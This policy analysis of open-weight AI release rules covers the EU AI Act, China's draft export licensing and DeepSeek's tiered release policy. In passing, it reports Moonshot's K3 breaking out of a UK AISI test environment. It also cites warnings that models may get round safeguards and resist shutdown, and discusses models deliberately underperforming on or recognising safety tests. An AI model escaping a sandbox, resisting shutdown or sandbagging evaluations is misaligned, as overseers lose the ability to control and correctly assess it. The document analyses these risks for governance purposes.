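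The EU regulates the largest platforms through the Digital Services Act. On 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect, the Commission used the Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about how they keep the apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Doing the same for a withdrawn AI model would be harder, because the Act's strictest rules cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which a site for AI developers may not have. The nudification apps are also illegal, whereas a model withdrawn because its developer skipped a risk assessment might still be legal for others to hold.

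Commercial users are a better target for enforcement. They can be located, they have customers and business to lose, and national authorities already supervise many of the AI products they sell. There are also more of them now. LB.ua reports, for example, that a leading German technology company announced in October that it was dropping Mistral in favour of Chinese open models. If the Commission ordered the model it uses off the market, such a company would probably switch again, even if the order were not addressed to it, because its customers would question its use of the model.

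That would limit the harm from faulty products, most of which reach people through businesses, but it would do almost nothing to stop a criminal with a private copy of the model. The Commission's best chance to limit deliberate misuse is in the weeks or months between a developer's notice and the release, when it can still ask for test results and demand changes.

But the Act has no waiting period, so a developer that has notified the Commission can publish as soon as it judges the risk acceptable, and the Commission has to object before then. The Commission also depends heavily on what the developer tells it. In November, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to learn to verify claims about compute and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in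 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If Moonshot had reported 15 trillion training tokens for K3 instead of 20 trillion, the model would have come in just under the threshold, and nobody could have checked the figure from the open weights.

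## China's draft export licensing and its developers' new caution

Developers in China make most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government is better placed than any other to stop a release before the weights are public. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of the largest and highest-ranked models, including their weights. It also promised to make the licence almost automatic for open-source releases, and analysts disagree about how much the proposal would restrict those releases.

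### Openness and control

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He offered four views on how AI should develop. He first called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", then for more awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers misread the phrase about open source as an endorsement of open-weight releases whatever the risk. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, and Chinese leaders have long paired development with security without saying which comes first. Mandarin also generally uses the same word for security and safety. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance development and security.

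China's earlier AI rules did little to settle the matter. Its main generative AI regulation, from 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Webster describes the rules for these services as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. But a company that puts weights online for foreigners to download is not running such a service.

This gap probably worried officials less than outsiders expected. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity repeatedly, platforms monitor what they post, and a top model can need millions of dollars of hardware. Webster therefore doubts that fear of dissidents using open-weight models would lead to a clampdown, and thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely cause. Open releases also brought Chinese companies users, investment and talent, and undercut their American competitors. The government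 could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 but did not, so he infers that officials found the risk acceptable.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes reports of closed-door talks since June between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits under discussion ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

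### What Announcement 48 covers

In Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology propose adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that Chinese organisations may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that recent additions had mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, fields where other countries depend on China. But the government had made an AI-related addition in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

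Twenty-three of the 40 technologies concern AI, and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

One ban covers AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other bans cover high-performance AI agents for the same settings and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licensing list includes AI that helps find software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. It also includes designs for advanced chips and the core technology of leading large models.

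This last entry matters most for open-weight releases. Core technology means the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of these criteria:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

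A separate entry would require a licence for models trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times presented important data and the 2-trillion size limit as joint conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate, and ChinaTalk also lists the size limit without a data condition. If they are right, a model over the size limit would need a licence whatever data it was trained on.

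The important-data entry has two exceptions. One is for data that the public can legally obtain. The other is for models whose training data is no more than 0.1 per cent important data, as long as this data does not substantially improve research in its field, the developer takes security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data. If officials measured the share in tokens, up to 20 billion of a model's 20 trillion training tokens could be important data.

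#### Which models cross the line

The computing limit is the same as California's and would not currently cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit.

The limit on parameters would have more effect. By Epoch's count in October, four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceeded it: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Counting parameters suits Chinese models because their developers, who are short of chips, often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights at a time. A model with exactly 2 trillion weights and K3's proportions would use about 74 billion of them for each token, so training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the computing limit, but the model would still need a licence because of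 its parameter count.

Developers choose their models' parameter counts, however, so they could stay just below 2 trillion. That may be difficult for those with plans for larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, and ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to cross the threshold too.

The top-ten criterion could cover almost any successful model. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but doesn't name them, and rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk points out that a high rank on one measure might be enough. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, training efficiency and safety. A model could therefore need a licence because it was unusually safe, even though officials defend the rule on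 safety grounds. One advantage of the criterion over a fixed number is that it moves with the frontier and doesn't need updating every year.

Many useful models will be well below these limits. In late November unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) described an open-weight model from the state-owned company China Telecom with 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the parameter limit. The company pretrained it on 8,192 Huawei chips. Unless the model ranked in the top ten or used important data, its weights would not need a licence as a large model's core technology.

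### When a model counts as an export

Whether a listed model needs a licence also depends on how foreigners access it. The table is based on the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters on 16 October and the law firm's interpretation of them. It covers models on the licensing list, not banned technologies.

| How people abroad use the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a hosted service | No licence |
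| As a small version running on their own device | No licence |
| From the developer's own servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| By downloading newly published open-source weights | Licence, which can be automatic |
| From weights that were already public | No licence |
| By receiving unpublished weights to run themselves | Ordinary licence |

The ministry said automatic licensing would essentially let companies export as soon as they had filed. It also promised further help for exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China supports, if the exports are for training, sharing technology or writing common rules.

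On safety grounds, the treatment of hosted services makes sense because the developer keeps control of the model. The treatment of published weights is harder to defend. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one German bank, but it could get an automatic licence to publish the same weights for anyone to download, including the bank and any criminal group. In its answers, the ministry doesn't mention a safety test as a condition of the automatic licence.

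This arrangement makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese technology while encouraging open source. ChinaTalk classes the entry on large models as mainly about intellectual property, and the entries on cyber abilities and training data as mainly about state security. The ministry, however, emphasised misuse, warning that non-state actors could use AI-generated malicious code against critical systems. It said its controls would keep AI under human control.

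For open-weight developers, the ban on malicious-code generators may matter more than the licensing of large models. A company can get a licence only for a restricted technology, so the promise of automatic licensing wouldn't help a model that officials had placed under the ban. It is unclear how they would treat a general-purpose model that was very good at writing malware. The draft's conditions on technical performance and sensitive targets may keep most such models out of the ban, but a cautious company would want its model to be clearly outside it.

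### Registration first, rules later

The licensing rules are still a proposal, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by that date.

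Registration gives officials information but isn't approval. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license. The form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, since developers have no contract with each person who downloads their published weights. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register.

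The rule on foreign control shows that the government is also worried about losing companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a state-media defence of the draft, cites a Chinese video-generation company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team and technology to the United States.

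Registration went smoothly at first. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that on 22 October, within six days of the announcement, an account run by the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open-source releases and licensed their technology for use abroad. State media had a reason to report success, and two cases don't show how officials would treat a more worrying model. By ChinaTalk's account, no DeepSeek model had more than 2 trillion parameters at the time, so the company may have registered because of its ranking or as a precaution.

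The public consultation closed on 15 November, and there has been no public sign of a final catalogue since. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was unsettled, and that the government had not released all the details of the easier licensing. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the measures a proposal.

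The ministries opened consultation on the previous revision on 2 January 2025 and published the final version on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). If the new catalogue also takes about six and a half months, it will be published in late April 2027. It could well take longer, because AI is a more complicated subject than battery materials.

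The wait for final rules could make releases less careful. The controls would not cover weights that are already public, and ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models first. A developer in a hurry has less time for testing, and its weights will still be public after the rules take effect.

### An end to large open releases, or an option to end them

On the more restrictive reading, the draft could keep China's best models from reaching foreign users. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese companies' work with global cloud providers to offer their most capable open-weight models. Colville also thinks it is unclear what the promised fast clearance would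 mean in practice. Delayed or blocked access to cloud providers would matter most for models as large as K3, which most customers use through a host.

Others see the draft mainly as a demonstration of power. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that the government is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so now. The ministry's statements support this reading better. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* repeats for foreign readers the promise that open-source exports could proceed on registration. If the government wanted to end large open releases, it would have had little reason to write an easier procedure for them and then publicise how smoothly DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered.

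But the option would be powerful. Almost every future Chinese flagship model would probably meet at least one criterion, so its developer would have to file before publishing. Officials could then slow or refuse a particular release without a new law, and foreigners might never learn why a model had not appeared. Developers also know that a serious attack using a published Chinese model could lead the government to end its lenient treatment of them all. That gives them a reason to be careful even if officials never refuse a licence.

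### What the developers changed

In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that several leading Chinese developers had begun to limit what they released. Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so users could not download or customise the full model. The move was notable because Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, though Alibaba had also kept some earlier top models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025.

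Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies reportedly reduced the models' offensive abilities while improving their defensive ones. Ding and Anderson don't give test results or explain whether the companies filtered the training data or only trained the models to refuse. Refusal training alone would offer much less protection once the weights were public.

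Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, said removing offensive material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. He added that no existing method could eliminate a model's risk.

Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and telling organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. Ding and Anderson date the release to August and an index of open models lists it under September, both before Announcement 48. An early warning lets an organisation repair the flaws the developer has found, but it doesn't protect against flaws that later users find, or protect people who haven't installed the repairs, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits showed.

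### Why they changed it

The companies had several reasons to act, and Alibaba's decision to withhold its model's weights reveals the least about safety because every plausible motive favoured it. Keeping the weights private prevents people from altering the model, sends customers to Alibaba's paid service, and, under the draft, lets the company serve foreign users without a licence. Alibaba had also taken part in the reported talks with officials. It might have withheld the weights even if it thought the model was harmless.

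The changes at Tencent and Moonshot are harder to explain by revenue, because a model with weaker hacking skills is less useful to some security firms and may be a worse programmer. Safety is a plausible reason. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Moonshot's K3 had recently broken out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

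Licensing is just as plausible an explanation, since both releases came after the government had proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. The two motives are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a company would reduce its models' offensive skills, and probably give safety as the reason, whether it feared the ban or an attack.

Z.ai issued its warnings before the draft existed, so they are somewhat better evidence of concern about misuse. But the company had reportedly been in talks with officials since June and may have known what they wanted. Official pressure continued in early November, when China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines and intended to build security into model development.

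Charles Li, the chief analyst at TeamT5, thinks the government is interested for a less reassuring reason: officials increasingly regard the cyber abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets to keep from foreigners. If he is right, a developer might publish a weakened model while the state used the full version, and outsiders could learn nothing about the full version from the public weights. The published model would still be less useful to criminals.

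## Tying release to capability thresholds

China's draft rules would require a licence based on a model's size or ranking. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a different test for its own releases, which depends on how each model compares with rivals in four dangerous fields.

Ideally, the decision to scrutinise a release would depend on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability in a dangerous field at which stricter rules apply. Measuring that ability takes time and expertise, so lawmakers and companies often use something easier to check. The table compares the main options.

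| What the threshold measures | Cost of checking it | How a developer could get round it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Almost nothing for the developer, but outsiders need its records | Report fewer training tokens, or distil a stronger model | Misses more models as training becomes more efficient |
| Number of parameters | Almost nothing, since anyone can count them in the published files | Stop just short of the limit | Misses more models as small ones improve |
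| Leaderboard rank | Little, because other people run the rankings | Enter a weaker version, or enter only after release | Keeps pace with progress, but older models drop out |
| Ability in a dangerous field | Days or weeks of expert work, and longer to build the tests | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | The line keeps its meaning, but the tests become too easy |
| Standing relative to the best open or closed model | The same expert work, plus tests of the rivals | Choose convenient tests or rivals | Rises as rivals advance |

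### What size reveals about a model

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and roughly four to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. The total is therefore:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

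The model's training compute is 10 per cent below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but the model meets China's parameter criterion. Training it on 34 trillion tokens would put it over the EU threshold, and reducing it to 1.99 trillion parameters would take it below China's. Neither change would much affect what an attacker could do with it.

A model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, would get the opposite result. Training it on the same 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold, but it would have only a twentieth of the parameters China's criterion requires.

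Neither number measures what the model can do. A developer could replace dangerous biology in the training data with other text, and both numbers would stay the same. It could also add a billion tokens of hacking exercises, which would take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one thirty-thousandth of the original total.

Distillation is a particular problem for compute thresholds. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to build that model, but wouldn't normally count it in its own total.

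Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less useful. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer in 2029 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2026 with an eighth of the compute. Parameter counts have the same weakness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did about as well as Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge related to biological risks, although K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many.

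Model size is still a good way to decide which developers to question. Developers know roughly how large a model will be before they train it, and a hospital adapting a small model would never have to think about the rule. The parameter count is also the only measure in the table that outsiders can confirm exactly from the published files, though by then it is too late to stop the release.

### Why a ranking is a poor substitute

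A model's rank is a poor measure of how capable it is. If five companies each release a better model, a model ranked eighth drops to thirteenth and a rule covering the top ten no longer applies to it, even though it is just as useful to an attacker as before.

General rankings also mix dangerous skills with harmless ones. Kimi K3 beat every leading American model in a coding ranking, and a regulator relying on that ranking would have treated Kimi K3 as more worrying than models that were much better at breaking into networks.

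Companies usually want a high rank because it brings in customers, so few would try to do badly. Timing is a greater difficulty, because a regulator needs to decide before the weights are public, and a new model may not have a rank until people have used it. Moonshot's delay in publishing K3's weights left time for a ranking, but other developers are not required to wait.

### Measuring the ability itself

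The Washington national security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese AI systems should be judged by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. K3, for example, did much worse than the best American models at attacking UK AISI's simulated company network, but it still completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

A capability threshold has to specify how often the model succeeds, which means running the test many times. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a 20 per cent success rate in attacks on a simulated network. A model with exactly that rate would still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Testers would need to see 14 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 per cent, or 59 if the threshold were a 5 per cent success rate.

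Ten attempts are therefore too few to settle a close case. K3's one success in ten is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. More attempts would be affordable, since 59 would cost about $5,000 at the $85 per attempt that UK AISI's simulation cost with Claude Opus 4.5. The main expense is paying experts to build a realistic network and get the model to perform as well as it can.

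Developers also have an incentive to get low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, unlike on ordinary benchmarks, where they gain from high scores and may train their models on similar questions to get them. A company can lower its model's score without lying by giving the model poor tools or too little time. An outside tester with the weights can correct for this by improving the tools and fine-tuning the model.

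Capability tests also soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. No model had finished that simulation before April 2026, but by November the best closed models were finishing it in most of their attempts. Even after testers have moved on to harder simulations, the ability to break into a small, weakly defended company remains a reasonable concern until companies improve their defences.

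### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each field, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the strongest models of any kind. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each field. A model could therefore be at L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks.

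| Level | How the model compares in that field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, and approval from its ethics committee |
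| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a written internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The safety margin at L3 is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that at L2, the company must also consider a staged release and prioritize safeguards that still work after publication. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

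DeepSeek's new ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

#### How DeepSeek assesses a model

DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. The company distinguishes, for example, between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to.

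That distinction is useful for judging loss of control, where the danger is the model's own behaviour. It is much less useful for judging misuse of published weights, because an attacker can train the model not to refuse. A model's low tendency to help with cyberattacks therefore shouldn't count for much in the decision to publish its weights.

DeepSeek also tests models intended for open release without the safeguards it runs around its hosted service. This is better than testing the hosted service alone, but a realistic test would also remove the model's trained refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

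For each danger, the company records how severe and how likely the harm would be, and how uncertain the estimate is. It also records what the release would add by itself and what it would add to a growing total. Recording the total addresses the objection that small increases can accumulate, but how much weight the committee gives that total will matter more.

DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose release. The card will confirm that the company has assessed the model, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision. That would be a considerable change. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites an October analysis by SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31 models.

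The policy may be partly for European readers. Its title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and the four fields closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice, though the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. But Chinese officials have also become more worried. In September a national standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist shutdown, according to Actualno.

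### Where real models would have landed

DeepSeek wrote its policy for its own models, but applying it to other companies' releases helps show how strict it is. In the July tests, K3 was better at exploiting browser flaws than GLM-5.2, which had probably been the best open-weight model until then, but well behind the best closed models. K3 would therefore have been at L2 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's own V4.1 Flash, which the company presented in September as record-breaking among open-source models on cybersecurity tasks, would also have been at L2.

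Neither model would have faced the L3 requirement for a documented safety margin, the part of the policy that attracted the most attention. Open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by several months, so a developer could keep releasing them for years without reaching L3. For now, the policy's effect depends mainly on how strictly the committee applies L2.

GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. By Z.ai's figures, it was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws but much worse at writing exploits. With Mythos 5 as the reference, GLM-5.3 would be at L3 on one of these cyberattack tests and L2 on the other. A company could honestly reach either answer, and would be tempted to choose the test that allowed the release. The policy would be stronger if it classified a model by its highest level on any important test.

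#### When the rivals improve

A level defined by comparison with rivals becomes more permissive as they advance. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scored 55 would be at L2, and one that scored 72 would be at L3. A year later, the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 90. DeepSeek could now treat its first model as L1 and its second as L2, even though both are as dangerous as before.

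DeepSeek could raise the lower threshold itself by publishing the model that scored 55. That model would become the strongest open-weight model, so a later one scoring 54 would need only the standard assessment.

The red lines are supposed to prevent this, because a model can do just as much harm after a rival releases a better one. But DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis only at L2 and above. If another company had carelessly published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could publish one almost as dangerous at L1, without that analysis.

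A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than K3 could, by being cheaper to run, help more attackers than K3 did, even though the company could reply that such a release would add little to what attackers can already download.

By contrast, a slowdown by closed developers could make DeepSeek's release rule stricter, which would be a welcome but accidental effect. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If closed developers slow down while DeepSeek keeps going, DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner.

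#### When the company is its own judge

The committee's members work for the company whose releases they judge, and several come from teams that build or sell the models. They also have a lot of discretion. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. An internal record of the safety margin will help the company remember why it made a decision, but outsiders can't check the margin because they can't see the record.

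Liu doubts that companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek faces this conflict because open releases attract developers who may later pay for its hosted service. The policy requires little commercial sacrifice while DeepSeek's models remain behind the frontier. If a model reached L3, DeepSeek could withhold the weights and still sell access, provided the hosted version passed its own assessment.

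DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. Commissioning an outside evaluation before each L2 or L3 release, and publishing the result whatever it was, would do more for the policy's credibility than adding members to the committee.

### How other developers draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its risk levels on what a model can do. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. For a hosted model, these can include filters and account checks. Neither applies to published weights, so a High rating is close to a ban on open release.

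This rule has a sound technical basis, but it also suits OpenAI, which earns most of its revenue from closed models. A company that publishes all its best models would lose much more under it. OpenAI's limit can also change, because of the clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's release.

Meta's February 2025 framework also based release on the harm a model could lead to. Meta classed a model as "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would not release it until the risk had fallen to "moderate". This was a more useful safeguard than the "critical" level, at which Meta would stop development, because Meta's model could stay below "critical" if a rival's was equally dangerous.

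Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta then released Llama 4, its most advanced series at the time, without publishing an assessment against this framework. The framework didn't require one. Unlike OpenAI, Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some companies publish weights to turn AI into a cheap commodity and raise demand for their other products.

When each company sets its own threshold, the results can be inconsistent. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, as they acknowledge, but no common test existed to determine whether it was.

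The mandatory tests for open and closed models that Dario Amodei proposed on Anthropic's behalf in July 2026 could provide one. They would also avoid two weaknesses of DeepSeek's policy, since developers couldn't opt out and the duty to test wouldn't depend on whether a rival had published something similar. Open-weight models would probably fail more often than closed ones with the same abilities, because their safeguards can be removed and so would count for little.

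Tying release to capability thresholds would help Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones and can afford the testing more easily than a small developer. But the thresholds would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and a law could reduce the burden on small companies by having a public body pay for the tests.

### Stricter lines for open weights, and release in stages

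In a joint framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues go further than Amodei by arguing that the capability threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. They reason that the developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk by monitoring customers and closing accounts.

The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can go straight to open release if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone altered it for harmful purposes. A yellow model needs restrictions or a staged release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the framework offers only wider measures, such as better defences.

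Tse and colleagues also compare a model with the best closed ones, but mainly to decide how much testing it needs. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at about the same level gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter checks. This is better than using the comparison to decide whether to release a model, because it saves money on testing weak models while leaving the red lines in place. It will still become too lenient over time, since a model well below the frontier in 2029 may be more dangerous than the best model of 2026. Lighter checks should therefore be limited to models below a fixed level of ability.

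Z.ai has a fairly clear commercial interest in the framework, since it publishes its GLM models and sells access to them. Light checks for models well below the closed frontier would spare many open-weight releases from heavier ones. But Z.ai also endorsed a lower threshold for models like its own, which an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to suggest.

#### What staging can achieve

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in three stages, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai then widened access, including through its hosted service, and finally published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations.

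These steps didn't prevent Epoch AI's later Firefox exploits, and perhaps no test would have changed Z.ai's decision. But a staged release reduces risk only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next, and a developer should say beforehand which results would do so.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose basing access to a model on its level of risk. Most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents them from copying the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open access.

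They leave the actual thresholds to government AI institutes and specialists in fields like chemical weapons. That is reasonable for a think tank without a laboratory, but it postpones the hardest decision. The middle option, a controlled download, is also fragile because a single leak makes it an open release, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A sandbox has this problem only if someone breaks into it.

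### What a workable rule has to specify

A rule that two honest assessors could apply in the same way would have to answer six questions:

- Which field does it cover? "Attacks on company networks" is more useful than "cyber", because a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them.
- What is the test? The rule should state the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget and how hard the testers must try to remove refusals and improve performance.
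- What is the baseline? The rule needs a fixed limit on ability, along with a comparison with models that people can already download.
- Who judges the result?
- What happens if the evidence is missing or unclear?
- When will someone review the limit?

For network attacks, the capability threshold might be a 20 per cent success rate against a simulated small company with active defenders. Developers would have to test any model that exceeded a training compute limit or performed close to the best open-weight model. Both criteria are inexpensive to check, and the test result would determine what happens to the weights. A developer that kept training compute just below the limit could still face a test because of its model's performance.

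Whoever judges a model against the thresholds shouldn't depend on its developer for future work. Özcan and colleagues think government AI institutes are well placed to set the thresholds and methods. They point to UK AISI's use of safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. DeepSeek's documented margin at L3 would be far more convincing as a safety case that an outsider could challenge.

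National interests could bias government institutes, however. An American institute might be harder on a Chinese model, and a Chinese one might be lenient with a national champion. Özcan and colleagues want the institutes to align their methods across borders, since people can download an open-weight model anywhere. Institutes from two rival countries could run the same test on the same files and compare the results without having to agree on policy.

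Test results will often be unclear, because a model may recognise that it is being tested or the testers may run out of time. A rule that allowed release unless someone proved the model dangerous would reward developers for testing badly. But no test can prove that a model is safe, so requiring such proof would prevent any capable model from being published. A reasonable default would be to let the developer offer a hosted service while delaying release of the weights, as Moonshot did with K3.

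The wait would need a time limit, or the judge could block a release by doing nothing. Thirty days would match the longest early-access period in the American voluntary review. If the testers hadn't finished by then, the developer could publish anyway. The thirty days wouldn't start until the developer had given the testers the model and the information they asked for.

Six months would be a sensible interval between reviews of the cybersecurity threshold, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in this area by about 4 to 7 months. Reviewers could then assess what the best closed models can do before many open-weight models can do the same. They could raise the threshold if companies had become harder to attack, or lower it if new tools had made existing models more dangerous. A rival's release alone wouldn't justify raising it.

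## What restrictions cost research, and how access can be kept

A rule that keeps a dangerous model's weights from attackers also keeps them from scientists. How much this hinders research depends on what the scientists would have done with the weights and whether they could do it another way.

### Research that needs the weights

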